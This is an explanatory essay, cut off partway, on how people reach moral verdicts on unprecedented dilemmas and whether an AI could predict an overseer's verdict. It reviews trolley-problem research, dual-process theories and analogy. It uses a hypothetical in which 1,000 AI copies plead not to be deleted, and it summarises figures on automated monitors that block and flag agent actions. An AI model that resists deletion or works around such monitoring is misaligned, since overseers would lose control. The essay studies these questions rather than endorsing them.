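# Moral judgment formed on the spot: how people reach verdicts on unprecedented dilemmas, and whether an AI can predict them

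## What is an unprecedented moral dilemma, and why would an AI predict someone's verdict on it?

A moral verdict is a person's answer to whether an act in a described case is right, wrong, permitted or required. Most verdicts people give are ones they reached earlier. For example, someone who has long thought it wrong to read other people's letters does not reconsider the question each time they receive a neighbor's mail by mistake. An unprecedented dilemma is a case on which a person has no earlier verdict and accepts no rule that settles the answer.

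Moral psychologists study how people reach verdicts on such cases. AI researchers have a more practical interest, because some proposed AI systems would act only with the approval of a particular human, the overseer. Such a system may have to predict the overseer's verdict and act on it before the overseer has given one. Whether it can do so depends partly on the AI and partly on how people form verdicts.

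### What counts as unprecedented

In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors create an embryo outside the body and then implant it in the uterus, was once a real example of an unprecedented dilemma for most people. Louise Brown, the first baby conceived this way, was born in England on 25 July 1978. Between 4 and 7 August, the polling company Gallup telephoned 2,684 American adults about the procedure. Kiefer (2003), in *Gallup Brain*, a look back at the company's old surveys, reports that 93% had heard of the birth, 60% favoured IVF and 28% opposed it. Only about 12% took neither side, less than two weeks after the news broke.

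The poll is good evidence that people can quickly reach verdicts on something new. It is weaker evidence of where those verdicts came from, because the question included a reason for each side. Respondents could oppose IVF as "not natural" or favour it because it would let otherwise childless couples have a child, so someone with no view could have taken one from the question. Others did not need those reasons. The general secretary of the National Conference of Catholic Bishops told the *Washington Post* that week that the scientific ability to alter conception did not bring with it the moral right to do so. Anyone who already accepted a rule against conception outside the body could apply it to IVF, so the dilemma was not new to them even though the technique was. Whether a dilemma is unprecedented therefore depends on the person and the date.

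An unprecedented dilemma is one where the moral question stays open after the facts are known. Part of the 1978 argument over IVF was about a medical fact, as doctors disagreed about whether a procedure that manipulated cells in this way could produce a normal baby. Someone who opposed IVF only because they feared it would harm the child had already settled the moral question, and the healthy births that followed would have answered their objection.

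People can also disagree about a case that is familiar to all of them. In 2024, according to Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos*, 82% of Americans called IVF morally acceptable and 10% called it wrong. (Gallup worded the 1978 question differently, so the two polls do not measure a rise from 60% to 82%.) The same respondents split 49% to 43% on destroying the frozen embryos that IVF creates. That split describes the population, but many people on each side have presumably held their view for years and, if asked, would repeat a verdict they had already reached. A case can also be new to everybody and still get much the same answer from nearly all of them.

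Hard cases are easier to confuse with new ones, since both make people hesitate. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, give a way to pull them apart. They showed people pairs of hypothetical patients and asked which should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, past violent crimes and years already spent on the waiting list. From each person's choices the researchers estimated how much weight that person put on each feature, using the model

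log-odds of choosing patient A = w₁(A₁ − B₁) + w₂(A₂ − B₂) + … + w₈(A₈ − B₈)

Here A₁ and B₁ are the two patients' values on the first feature, and w₁ is the weight this person gives it. If the sum is far from zero, one patient is clearly the better choice by the person's own standards. If it is near zero, the researchers count the case as difficult for that person. A hard kidney case is therefore one in which the person has a weight for every feature, but the weighted considerations balance. The task also soon becomes familiar, because each session has sixty comparisons and there are up to five sessions.

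In an unprecedented dilemma, at least one weight is missing. The equation is a simplification, and people may not judge by weighing features at all, but it makes the difference easy to see in an invented example.

A company runs 1,000 copies of an AI assistant. The copies ask the company not to delete them. Deleting them would free enough computing power to finish a vaccine design a week sooner. May the company delete them?

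Most people hold rules that nearly cover this case, such as that it is wrong to kill someone who asks to live and that it is fine to delete software one owns. But each rule assumes an answer to the question of whether a copy is someone. Part of that question is factual, as is the question of how many people would fall ill during the extra week. A careful questioner would stipulate these facts, for example that the copies do have experiences and that one more copy of the same assistant will keep running elsewhere whatever happens. It would still be unclear whether deletion amounts to a thousand deaths, one death, or something closer to losing the memory of an afternoon. Few overseers will already have an opinion about that, and measuring the copies further would not give them one.

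### Switch and Push

Researchers write their own dilemmas because they cannot wait for another technology like IVF to raise a new one. The most common are sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several others, and two of these dominate the literature.

In *Switch*, a runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot get off the track. A bystander can throw a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead.

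In *Push*, a runaway trolley is again heading for five people. The bystander stands on a footbridge above the track, next to a very large man. The only way to stop the trolley is to push the man off the bridge into its path, which would kill him but save the five.

The same number of people die in both cases, yet in many surveys about 90% of respondents choose to divert the trolley in Switch, while a majority disapprove of pushing the man in Push. The English philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the runaway tram to modern philosophy in 1967, in an essay on abortion, with the driver making the choice. Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American philosopher, later gave the trolley problem its name. The problem is what principle, if any, could justify answering the two cases differently. One old candidate is the doctrine of double effect, which permits a harm that a person foresees as a side effect of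 doing good but forbids a harm that the person intends as the means. The doctrine would permit diverting the trolley in Switch, because the five would survive even if the side track were empty, and forbid pushing the man in Push, because his body is what stops the trolley.

Verdicts on these cases also change with the details. If the man on the bridge is the villain who tied the five to the track, most people will push him. If the one person on the side track is the respondent's relative or partner, far fewer will throw the switch.

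Switch and Push only partly fit the definition of an unprecedented dilemma. Hardly anyone has had to make such a choice, and a person who accepts both "do not kill" and "save more lives rather than fewer" may have no further rule that ranks the two. But Frank Chapman Sharp put a version of the trolley problem to undergraduates at the University of Wisconsin in 1905, with the switchman's own child on the side track, and there are now popular books and many internet jokes about it. A participant in a study today may well have already reached a verdict on Switch. The invented copies share little with either case apart from the trade of some lives, or possible lives, for others.

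What people do in a dilemma may differ from their verdict on it. In 2017 a group led by Michael Stevens, who makes the YouTube series *Vsauce*, left seven people one at a time in what each believed was a real railway switching station, with monitors showing a train approaching five workers. Five of the seven did not divert it. Seven people are too few to establish a rate, and someone who freezes in a panic isn't expressing a moral opinion. Still, the gap between that result and the usual 90% in favor of diverting is a reason to treat verdicts and conduct separately. An AI that defers to an overseer is trying to predict the overseer's verdict.

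### Why an AI would predict instead of asking

The obvious way to learn what an overseer thinks is to ask. Some designs include this step. Under mentor deference, an AI hands a decision to a human (the "mentor" in some technical papers) whenever it is not confident enough to act alone. This would work well in the case of the 1,000 copies, because there is one decision, a week is at stake, and the overseer can spend an evening on it.

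AI agents, which carry out many-step work with little human direction, make too many decisions for people to review each one. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes figures on how the AI company oversees its agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a news report on that post, says that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect, usually within seconds, and analysed more than a billion agent decisions over the month. It blocked roughly 21,000 of them, or about one in 47,000, a ratio also given in CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next*. A second system reviewed the agents' activity afterwards and flagged around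 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 a week reached a human.

These figures, which come from the company itself, show how little of the work humans could check. Spending thirty seconds on each of the month's billion decisions would take more than eight million hours, the full-time work of about 52,000 people. But the monitors look for dangerous behaviour, so the figures do not show anyone predicting a moral verdict.

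Nearly all those decisions are presumably routine. Suppose, as a guess, that one in a million raised a moral question new to the overseer. That would make about 1,000 questions a month, or 33 a day, which a small staff could answer. But something has to find those 33 among more than 30 million daily decisions, and letting a decision through without asking means predicting that the overseer would not have minded. So even a system designed to ask about every difficult case has to predict which cases the overseer would find difficult.

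Planning increases the number of verdicts an agent needs. An agent that compares fifty ways of doing a job has to rate how acceptable each one is, though it will use only one. A person who supplied all these ratings would spend most of the day judging options the agent never used.

Some people reject prediction even when time is short. An automated car may have less than a second before a collision, but a commission that the German government appointed in 2016 to study automated driving concluded that a decision between one human life and another depends on the actual situation and cannot be standardised in advance. In the commission's view, a technical system should not replace or anticipate a responsible driver's decision, and engineers should build cars that avoid such situations. An AI could similarly refrain from doing anything it cannot ask about first. That is sensible where delay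 does little harm. It helps less with the 1,000 copies, because leaving them running is one of the two answers to the dilemma and would harm people who needed the vaccine that week.

### What there is to predict

Predicting someone's view on a settled question means guessing an opinion they already hold. Gallup found in 2024 that 63% of Americans who attend religious services every week think IVF is morally acceptable, compared with 91% of those who seldom or never attend. Knowing how often someone attends services therefore improves a guess about their view, and knowing what they said last year would improve it far more.

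An American adult who, on 24 July 1978, had never thought about conception outside the body may not have had a single verdict on IVF to predict. The person was disposed to give some answer if a pollster called, but that answer may have depended on how the pollster put the question. Gallup's question offered two reasons, and a different pair might have drawn a different answer from the same person on the same evening. A predictor could get one of these answers right and another wrong, and before anyone has asked the question, it is not obvious which answer counts as the person's verdict.

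Another reply is that people's values fix the answer before they think about it, as the rules of arithmetic fix a sum that nobody has done yet. This must be right for some cases. A person who accepts that one may never destroy anything that asks to live is committed to sparing the copies, even if they have never considered the case. But a case settled by a rule the person already accepts is, by definition, not unprecedented for them. When a person's values are relevant to a case but don't settle it, the verdict may not exist until somebody asks for it.

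Much work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, overlooks this. Keswani and colleagues point out that the usual methods collect people's moral preferences once and treat them as fixed. Yet even in the kidney study, participants changed their answer to the same comparison 6–20% of the time. If verdicts shift that much when people have all the relevant weights, they are probably no steadier when a weight is missing, but the kidney study did not test this inference. Its repeated comparisons varied in difficulty, from seven features against one to four against four, but all the features were ones people readily understand.

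Few studies vary how new a dilemma is to participants, and the nearest available evidence comes from stylised dilemmas like Switch, Push and the kidney pairs. A direct test would match cases for difficulty and compare people who had met them before with people who had not. But to check whether a verdict is steady, researchers have to ask a participant about the same case repeatedly, which makes the case familiar.

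## Does the verdict come from intuition or from reasoning?

If an overseer has no verdict on a case until somebody asks, predicting the verdict means predicting how the overseer will reach it. Psychologists long assumed that people reach moral verdicts by reasoning. Lawrence Kohlberg, whose work shaped the field from the 1960s, told people about a man named Heinz, who must decide whether to steal a drug that may save his dying wife, and studied how they resolved the conflict. Kohlberg thought that feelings could play a part in the decision, but that people made it by conscious reasoning. If he was right, anyone predicting a verdict would need to know the person's principles and how well the person applies them. If verdicts come from quick intuitions instead, those principles could be a poor guide, and knowing what triggers the intuitions would matter more.

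### Haidt's social intuitionist model

The psychologist Haidt argued in *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail* (2001) that intuition usually comes first and that people reason afterwards to defend it. He defines a moral intuition as a judgment that appears suddenly in consciousness, with a feeling of good or bad, and without any awareness of having searched for or weighed evidence. Reasoning has steps, and the person is aware of at least some of them. Haidt counts both as forms of thinking, so he is not contrasting emotion with thought.

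His model starts with an eliciting situation, an event that someone sees or hears about. Six links connect this event to what people think and tell each other. Suppose two colleagues, Ana and Ben, hear that the company plans to delete its 1,000 AI copies.

1. Intuitive judgment: the plan strikes Ana as wrong the moment she hears of it.
2. Post-hoc reasoning: when Ben asks why, she looks for arguments that support the verdict she already has.
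3. Reasoned persuasion: she puts those arguments to Ben. Haidt thinks that arguments like hers work, when they do, by triggering a new intuition in the listener, for example by getting Ben to picture the copies pleading.
4. Social persuasion: Ben moves towards Ana's verdict because he likes her and knows what she thinks, without hearing any argument.
5. Reasoned judgment: Ana reasons her way to a verdict that goes against her own intuition.
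6. Private reflection: Ana imagines being someone who catches the disease in the extra week, and feels a new intuition that conflicts with the old one. She then goes with the stronger of the two, or uses a principle to choose.

Haidt expects the first four links to account for most moral judgment. He thinks people seldom change a verdict by reasoning alone, and mainly when their initial intuition is weak and they have attention to spare. When reasoning conflicts with a strong intuition, they may state the reasoned verdict but still have the intuition. The exception for weak intuitions is important for unprecedented dilemmas because a case unlike any the person has met may stir little feeling.

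Some of Haidt's evidence comes from a 1993 study in which he, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias gave Americans and Brazilians stories about offensive but harmless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag or eating one's dead pet dog. Most participants agreed that nobody was hurt, yet they usually called the acts wrong. Their ratings of how much it would bother them to watch an act predicted their verdicts better than their beliefs about harm did. That fits the idea that the feeling produced the verdict, but people may also feel bothered by an act because they think it is wrong. Haidt makes the same kind of objection to a rival study, which found that people who believed that life begins at conception tended to oppose abortion. He points out that their opposition to abortion could have produced the belief.

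Experimenters have tried to isolate the effect of feeling by inducing disgust with something unrelated to the story, such as a bad smell. Across 50 such experiments, the effect on moral verdicts was tiny, and it vanished after a correction for publication bias. Disgust at a smell differs from disgust at the act itself, so Haidt could still be right, but the result doesn't support him. *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task*, a preregistered experiment with 1,686 participants, is more favourable to him. It used a task designed to produce moral dumbfounding, in which people hold to a verdict while admitting they can give no reason for it. Under cognitive load, meaning a second task that takes up attention, participants gave fewer reasons but did not change their verdicts.

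Few people had probably thought about cleaning a toilet with a flag before, but most had presumably learned to treat flags with respect. The stories therefore show that intuition can extend an old lesson to an odd case, but they are weaker evidence about cases where no old lesson applies. Haidt offers the model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact, because much of his evidence comes from outside moral psychology.

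He also warns that Kohlberg-style interviews may create the reasoning they are meant to measure. A stranger who challenges every answer forces people to search for reasons, and that search can temporarily change their attitudes. An AI that questioned an overseer at length might likewise change the overseer's verdict.

### Greene's dual-process theory

Joshua Greene, an American psychologist and philosopher, gives private reasoning a larger role. To explain why verdicts on Switch and Push differ, he proposes that the thought of some harms, especially direct physical ones, triggers an automatic aversion. A slower process of reasoning weighs harms against benefits and can override that aversion. Throwing a switch provokes little aversion, so the slower reasoning usually decides. Pushing a man to his death provokes a lot, and few people override it.

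Researchers often call a verdict in favour of the sacrifice utilitarian or consequentialist, and a verdict against it deontological. *Moral Judgment and Decision Making* (Bartels, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) defines consequentialism as the view that outcomes alone determine whether an act is right. Deontology also considers outcomes but gives more weight to moral rules, such as those about rights and duties. Someone who would divert a trolley may not hold either philosophy, so "cost-benefit verdict" and "refusal" are safer names for the two answers.

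Greene and colleagues published the two founding experiments in 2001. In each, nine people lay in a brain scanner and judged whether the actions in 60 written dilemmas were appropriate. The researchers classed moral cases like Push as personal and cases like Switch as impersonal. Quinlan and Cohen (2025) recount in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* that personal cases produced more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and two other areas that researchers then associated with emotion. Impersonal cases produced more activity in areas associated with working memory, which people use to hold information in mind while they think.

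Quinlan and Cohen object that this compares one kind of case with another, so it does not show that people who approved of pushing used different brain areas from people who refused. Greene's group compared verdicts in a 2004 follow-up and found more activity in an area linked to cognitive control when people approved of a personal harm in a difficult case. But this is still a correlation, and that area is active in many kinds of mental work.

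The 2001 study also timed the answers. People took longer to call a personal harm appropriate than to call it inappropriate, and Greene's group interpreted the delay as a sign that they were overcoming an emotional response. In 2009 Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the difference came from a few cases that almost everybody rejected quickly. In one, an architect considers pushing his hated boss off a building. People can reject that without weighing lives, and these quick refusals lowered the average time for all refusals. The difference disappeared when McGuire's group removed such cases. Greene accepted the correction, and the response times no longer support his theory.

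In his group's next test, in 2008, 82 participants judged dilemmas either normally or while watching a stream of digits for a particular number. If cost-benefit verdicts need effortful reasoning and refusals do not, the digit task should interfere only with cost-benefit verdicts. The task did slow cost-benefit verdicts but not refusals. However, people gave cost-benefit verdicts about as often with the task as without it.

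*Bright mind, moral mind?* (Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues, 2019) lists two later attempts that failed to reproduce the slowing, one with 311 participants and the other with 85. The larger was part of *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, a 2016 study by Gustav Tinghög and colleagues, who also tested time pressure on about 1,100 people. Those who had to hurry gave cost-benefit verdicts in 48.6% of dilemmas, and those who had to wait did so in 45.3%. The difference could be due to chance, and its direction is opposite to the one Greene predicted.

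Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022), in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, found a larger shift in the same direction among 119 Japanese women students. The share of cost-benefit verdicts fell from 52.9% when the students answered quickly to 43.7% when they deliberated, and to 37.0% after a group discussion. The same students answered each time, so repetition may explain some of the fall.

Attempts to make people more reflective have fared no better. In a 2012 experiment, Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Greene had participants solve puzzles with a tempting wrong answer either before or after judging three dilemmas. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, the ball costs five cents, though ten comes to mind first. A student report, *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)* (Pereira, 2024),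 gives the results. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who did the puzzles first rated the sacrifices 3.77 for acceptability, against 3.25 for people who did them afterwards. The ratings were 3.19 against 2.99 in a repeat with about 300 people, and 3.54 against 3.66 in one with 84. The difference was not statistically significant in either repeat.

Across 68 studies of sacrificial dilemmas, with some 14,000 participants, deliberation had an average effect of 0.06 standard deviations in the direction Greene predicted. That is too small to distinguish confidently from zero, and corrections for publication bias remove it. How much people deliberate, at least in the minutes an experiment allows, seems to have little general effect on their verdicts.

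Some evidence still links reasoning to cost-benefit verdicts. In *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*, Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020) found an association across several measures of reasoning. Intelligence does not seem to explain it. Bostyn and colleagues tested 675 people in three studies and found a correlation of −0.02 between cognitive ability and a preference for the cost-benefit answer. They suggest that motivation may matter instead. People who like to think things over take longer, and the delay itself may let the aversion fade.

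### The two-response experiments

In *The intuitive greater good*, Bago and De Neys (2018) asked each participant to answer the same dilemma twice to see whether individuals changed their minds, which comparing hurried people with unhurried ones may not show. Participants gave their first answer before a deadline while remembering a pattern of dots, which left little opportunity to deliberate. They then saw the dilemma again and could take as long as they liked over a final answer.

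If Greene's original account is right, most people who end with the cost-benefit verdict should begin with a refusal and then correct it. In Bago and De Neys's four studies, however, more than 70% of final cost-benefit verdicts came from people who had already given that answer under cognitive load, so they had no initial refusal to correct.

Bago and De Neys conclude that people can have an intuition about the greater good as well as one against doing harm. The verdict then depends on how strong each intuition is and how much they differ in strength. *Dual processes and moral conflict* (Białek and De Neys, 2017) also supports a conflict of this kind. People who refused a sacrifice were less confident when refusing would lead to more deaths than it prevented, even when a second task kept them busy.

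These results also have limits. Someone who knows the trolley problem could give a remembered verdict within the deadline, so the fast answer would come from earlier thought. Comparing one life with five is also easy. Working out whether deleting a copied program ends a life takes longer, and we shouldn't expect people to sense the greater good quickly before they know what to count.

Greene has changed his position in response, accepting in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023) that sacrificial dilemmas do not set a fast process against a slow one. He still argues for two processes, relying particularly on studies of patients with brain damage. In a 2007 study, six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area involved in emotional responses, were more willing than other people to approve of directly harming one person to save others. This is good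 evidence that emotion contributes to refusals, but it doesn't show that approving takes deliberation, and six patients are too few to estimate how large emotion's contribution is in everyone else.

### One verdict from different mixtures

Sacrificial dilemmas have another defect as a test, which is that they don't show why a person approves of the sacrifice. The person may care a great deal about the five, or may simply not mind harming the one. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* describes both explanations. People with alexithymia have trouble identifying their own emotions. In 2013, Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski published a method called process dissociation that separates the two explanations.

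They added dilemmas in which the harm is not worth it. In one version someone could torture a person to stop a bomb from exploding. In the other, the torture would only stop the person from vandalising a bus stop. Concern for the greater good favours torture in the bomb case but opposes it in the vandalism case, while aversion to harm opposes it in both. Conway and Gawronski assume that the greater good decides a person's answer with probability U. When it doesn't, aversion to harm decides with probability D. If neither does, the person accepts the harm. It follows that

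refusals in vandalism cases = U + (1 − U) × D

refusals in bomb cases = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second line from the first gives U, and dividing the share of refusals in bomb cases by (1 − U) gives D. Suppose Ana, Ben and a man who answers by flipping a coin all judge ten cases of each kind.

| | Refusals, vandalism cases | Refusals, bomb cases | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
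| Ben | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| Coin-flipper | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Both considerations move Ana strongly and Ben only weakly, but a survey with only bomb cases would not distinguish them, because each refuses half the time. A predictor trained only on those cases would predict that they agree about the vandal, and would be wrong about one of them.

In Conway and Gawronski's own experiment, with 57 participants, cognitive load lowered U substantially and left D about the same. This result is closer to Greene's prediction than most of the load results are, but the sample was small. In another of their samples, of 112 people, those who reported more empathic concern had a higher D.

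The equations give the coin-flipper a D of 0.50 even though he has no moral inclinations, which illustrates why some psychologists distrust these numbers. Quinlan and Cohen argue that process dissociation depends on three doubtful assumptions: that people use only these two kinds of reasoning, that each kind always favours the same answer in a given case, and that nobody makes a mistake in applying them. The estimates are a useful summary of someone's answers, but they can't prove that two processes produced those answers.

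Refusing a sacrifice usually also means doing nothing, so some people may refuse Push because they are reluctant to act at all. Gawronski and other colleagues later extended the method to account for this. Their CNI model estimates sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms and a general preference for inaction. Each scenario needs four variants, which combine good or bad overall consequences with a norm that forbids or demands the action.

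Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023), in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, used this model to study what people reason about, not only how long they take. In their first experiment, 165 people judged 48 dilemmas, four variants of each of 12 scenarios. Half the participants were told to trust their gut reactions. The others had to think of reasons that would justify their answers, and knew they would have to explain some of them. The two groups hardly differed on the trolley-like variants. Across all four variants, however, thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to norms but had no reliable effect on their sensitivity to consequences. Ng and colleagues reproduced the effect on sensitivity to norms in two further experiments. Evidently people can reason their way to a refusal, perhaps because "killing is wrong" is an easy reason to give someone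 else.

The CNI model has not resolved the conflict among the load experiments. Two 2017 studies found that load increased people's general preference for inaction without changing their sensitivity to consequences or norms. In *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* (2025), people under heavy load were more likely to choose the cost-benefit option when it required an action. The philosopher Stephen Butterfill writes in his lecture notes *Conflicting Evidence against a Dual-Process Theory of Moral Judgement* that it is hard to find any view that fits both the 2017 findings and those of Bago and De Neys, taken at face value.

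### Valuing actions and valuing outcomes

Fiery Cushman, a psychologist at Harvard, proposed in 2013 that the important division is between valuing actions and valuing outcomes. He took the idea from reinforcement learning, the study of how animals and machines learn from reward. One way to learn is to keep a running value for each action and adjust it after every experience:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

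Here α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a child gets a scolding worth −10 every time she shoves somebody, and α is 0.2. The value of shoving starts at 0 and falls to −2 after one scolding, −3.6 after two and about −4.9 after three. She learns an aversion to shoving that contains no information about what shoving causes. Similarly, a rat trained for a long time to press a lever for food may keep pressing when it is no longer hungry.

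The alternative is planning, which uses knowledge of cause and effect to work out where an action would lead and values the action by its outcome. In Push, planning favours the shove because five people survive and one dies, but the learned value of shoving is strongly negative. In Switch, planning also favours acting, and throwing a switch has no strongly negative learned value because few people have ever got into trouble for it. Cushman can therefore explain why people judge the two cases differently without opposing emotion to reason, because both systems assign value and involve computation.

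Direct evidence shows that actions themselves can be aversive. In 2012 Cushman and colleagues had people perform pretend harms, such as hitting a fake leg with a hammer, which they knew would injure nobody. Participants' blood vessels constricted more than when they watched someone else do the same thing or made similar movements that didn't simulate harm. Bostyn and colleagues cite work showing that people with high empathic concern refuse to sacrifice someone because the action repels them, not because they feel more for the victim.

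Almost nobody has been punished for pushing a man off a bridge, so the aversion must spread from milder acts to more serious ones. The learning rule doesn't determine how far it spreads unless someone also specifies which actions count as similar. For a new kind of action, those similarities are much of what a predictor needs to know.

### Can a quick verdict contain earlier reasoning?

Cushman's child learned from scoldings, but people can also train their own intuitions, as David Pizarro and Paul Bloom argued in a 2003 reply to Haidt. Someone who gives up meat after reading about slaughterhouses may come to feel disgust at the sight of a steak. Their later verdicts on meat would be fast and involve no awareness of steps, which fits Haidt's definition of an intuition, but they would result from an argument the person once considered. Haidt accepted that this can happen but replied that it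 is uncommon in everyday life.

Refusals are less crude than the phrase "gut reaction" suggests. The philosopher Guy Kahane argues in *Intuitive and Counterintuitive Morality* (2014) that they respond to a complex range of interacting factors. He cites an experiment by his own group in which a drug that lowers bodily arousal led people to refuse more often. If refusals were a product of bodily alarm, the drug should have led people to refuse less often.

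Some refusals also seem to come from applying a rule. Bartels and colleagues describe a study in which people could open a dam, killing two species of fish downstream to save twenty upstream. Participants who had said that no benefit could justify causing an extinction were less likely to open it. Opening a dam doesn't involve the physical contact that makes Push repellent, so a personal rule is a more natural explanation than immediate horror. The study does not show how participants acquired the rule.

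Response times cannot show how often this happens, because they measure how long an answer takes, not where it came from. A better test would follow people from before they first consider an argument until long afterwards, to see whether they come to reach its conclusion quickly. None of the experiments on Greene's theory does this. They do show that a fast verdict is not necessarily thoughtless, and De Neys (2020) adds in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy* that researchers are not justified in assuming the deliberate verdict is the correct one.

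### What to expect when there is no learned response

The most useful case for comparing the accounts is an overseer who has never thought about copied minds and now reads about the 1,000 copies. On Haidt's account, the overseer may still have an intuition, because a plea for life resembles pleas they have heard from people or read in novels. If that intuition is weak, private reasoning could decide the verdict, which Haidt thinks is rare. Haidt also expects two people to converge when at least one of them starts without a strong intuition. The verdict might then depend on whom the overseer talks to first, including an AI that explains the case.

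Greene's original theory points to deletion, because without an automatic aversion there is nothing to override, and the vaccine would save lives. In 2014, Greene argued that people should distrust their automatic responses to unfamiliar problems, since neither evolution, culture nor personal experience has had a chance to train those responses. But cost-benefit reasoning needs quantities, and the overseer does not know how many deaths, if any, to count. Bago and De Neys would compare the strength of the competing intuitions. If both are weak and nearly equal, a small change in either could reverse the verdict.

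Cushman's account predicts, more specifically, that deleting the copies should arouse almost no aversion, whatever it does to them, because most people have deleted files thousands of times without harm or blame. Refusals should be more common if the overseer had to smash a thousand pleading robots with a hammer, even if the same copies were lost and the same vaccine gained. If Pizarro and Bloom are right, the overseer's earlier conclusions about related questions might be a better predictor, such as whether animals matter morally or whether a perfect duplicate of a person would be the same person. Experimenters could test both predictions by asking participants those questions some weeks beforehand and then varying only the method of destruction.

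Planning has the same problem as Greene's cost-benefit reasoning, because the overseer has no value to assign to the outcome. They would have to find a value or judge the case another way, such as by asking what would happen if every company did the same or what everyone affected could agree to.

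## How do people judge a case that no rule they hold covers?

An overseer with no learned response to the 1,000 copies, and no value to put on their survival, might still reach a verdict methodically. English speakers can tell whether a sentence nobody has ever uttered is grammatical, because they apply rules they already know. If people judge new moral cases as systematically, someone who knew the method and the facts could predict an overseer's verdict before the overseer had thought about the case. Psychologists have proposed that people may analyse the structure of the act, compare it with a case they remember, ask what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same, or imagine what those affected would agree to.

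### Moral grammar

In *Universal moral grammar* (2007), the legal scholar John Mikhail takes the comparison with language literally. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that speakers unconsciously follow rules of grammar, and Mikhail thinks people follow moral rules in the same way. In his view, the moral rules apply to the structure of an act, not to the words that describe it.

The listener hears a description of a case and works out the order of events, what causes what, and which effects are good or bad. The listener then infers which effects the agent intends and which are side effects. In Push, the harm to the man is a means to the agent's goal, while in Switch the death is a side effect.

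Applying two rules familiar to lawyers to this structure then gives a verdict. One forbids intentional battery, roughly the deliberate harming of someone through contact they have not consented to. The other, the doctrine of double effect, can excuse the death in Switch but not the battery in Push.

Mikhail reports that 92% of a diverse group of people said it would be wrong for a surgeon to kill a healthy person and give the organs to dying patients, although nearly as many would permit diverting the trolley. Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke had found similar regularity in *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar* (1998), when they asked 125 people aged 18 to 60 whether various actions were permissible. Men and women largely agreed, and their verdicts fitted the researchers' diagrams of the acts. Small changes of wording that altered an act's structure also shifted the verdicts, though people gave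 widely varying principles to explain their judgments. The one-page report has no figures for how closely people agreed.

Mikhail also argues that the moral rules are partly innate, though he claims only modest support for this. Prediction depends on whether the rules carry over to new cases, not on whether they are innate. The evidence that they carry over comes from new arrangements of familiar parts, such as people, deaths and bodies in the way of trains. The copies are more like an unknown word than an unusual sentence, because we can't apply the rule against battery until we decide whether a copy counts as a victim.

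### Analogy

People can judge an unclear case by comparing it with a clear one they remember. They match up the parts of the two cases, notice in the new one whatever stood out in the old one, and move towards the old verdict. Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014), in *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas*, illustrate this with an advertisement once shown in cinemas, which told viewers that they wouldn't steal a car or a television, and then that downloading a pirated film is stealing.

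Wiegmann and Waldmann developed their theory to explain why judging Push first makes people less likely to approve of diverting the trolley in Switch, while judging Switch first does not make them more willing to push the man. A general wish to be consistent doesn't explain this asymmetry, because it should work in both directions.

Their explanation is that Switch has one causal path from the switch to the rescue and another from the switch to the death, and a person can concentrate on either. After Push has drawn attention to killing, the path to the death stands out in Switch too. In Push, however, the only path to the rescue passes through the man's body, so nobody can concentrate on the rescue and leave out the killing. Wiegmann and Waldmann therefore expect a verdict to carry over only when the second case has a path that matches the one that stood out in the first, and people normally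 judge the two cases differently.

They also describe a reversed Push, in which a bystander shoves three people off the track and the trolley rolls on to kill one person further along. Here the rescue leads to the death. The theory predicts that people will still approve of this shove after judging the original Push.

These predictions are precise, but they concern how one verdict shifts another. The theory assumes that people already have a usual response to the second case, and they may not have one for an unprecedented dilemma. The experimenters also choose the earlier case, while an overseer has to think of one unaided. *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy* points out that a judge must follow a precedent even when they disagree with it, whereas someone reasoning by ordinary analogy picks a source case from several candidates. These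 may include fiction and folklore. *Analogy and Moral Decision Making* (Dehghani, Gentner and colleagues, 2009) studied whether people apply their culture's central stories to new moral situations. If they do, a predictor would need to know the stories an overseer grew up with as well as the cases they have judged.

### What if everyone felt free to do that?

*The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) provides the most detailed evidence of a method for judging new cases. Universalization means judging an act by what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but everyone is already free to become one and few people want to. The judgment therefore depends on the number of interested parties, meaning those who would do the act if they thought it permissible.

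Levine and colleagues needed cases where universalization gives a different answer from other methods, so they used what they call threshold problems, in which an act harms nobody if a few people do it but everyone if many do. In their main story, twenty people on holiday fish in a lake. A new hook would let each of them catch far more. If fewer than three people use it, nothing bad happens, but if more than seven do, the fish population will collapse by the end of the summer. One of the twenty, John, wants to use the hook.

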